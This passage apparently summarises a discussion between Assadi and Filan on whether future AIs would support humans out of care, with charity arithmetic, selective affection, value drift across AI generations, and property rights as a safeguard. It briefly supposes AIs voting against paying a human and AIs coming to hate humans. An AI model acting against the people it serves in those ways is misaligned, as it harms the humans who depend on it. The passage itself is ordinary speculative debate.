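If digital minds cared about humans for their own sake, they might pay without expecting anything in return. Assadi thinks that AIs will probably love humans at first, somewhat as people love dogs, and gives Claude, Anthropic's AI, as an example. Filan replies that Claude's attitude is little evidence of how other companies' AIs will feel.

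The number of AIs that would have to care about humans depends on how much AIs earned. Suppose that 1 percent of the 100 trillion AIs cared enough to support humans voluntarily. There would be 100 donors per human, and each would have to give $400 a year to provide that human with $40,000. If AIs earned $400 a year, this would take their entire income. If 10 percent cared, each would have to give a tenth of its income. Charity could therefore support humans comfortably if many AIs cared or if AIs were rich, but not if the donors were both few and poor.

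Affection can also be selective. Many people spend heavily on their own dog and nothing on strays. An AI might be devoted to the family it works for and still vote against paying Ben.

Designers could try to give AIs a broader concern for all humans, but Assadi expects values to drift as later AIs replace earlier ones. Assadi therefore sees property rights as a safeguard for when AIs no longer care about humans. Filan raises the worry that AIs trained to think constantly about humans might be more likely to hate them than AIs with unrelated goals. Assadi finds this plausible but doubts it is true, since efforts to give AIs good values seem to be working so far.
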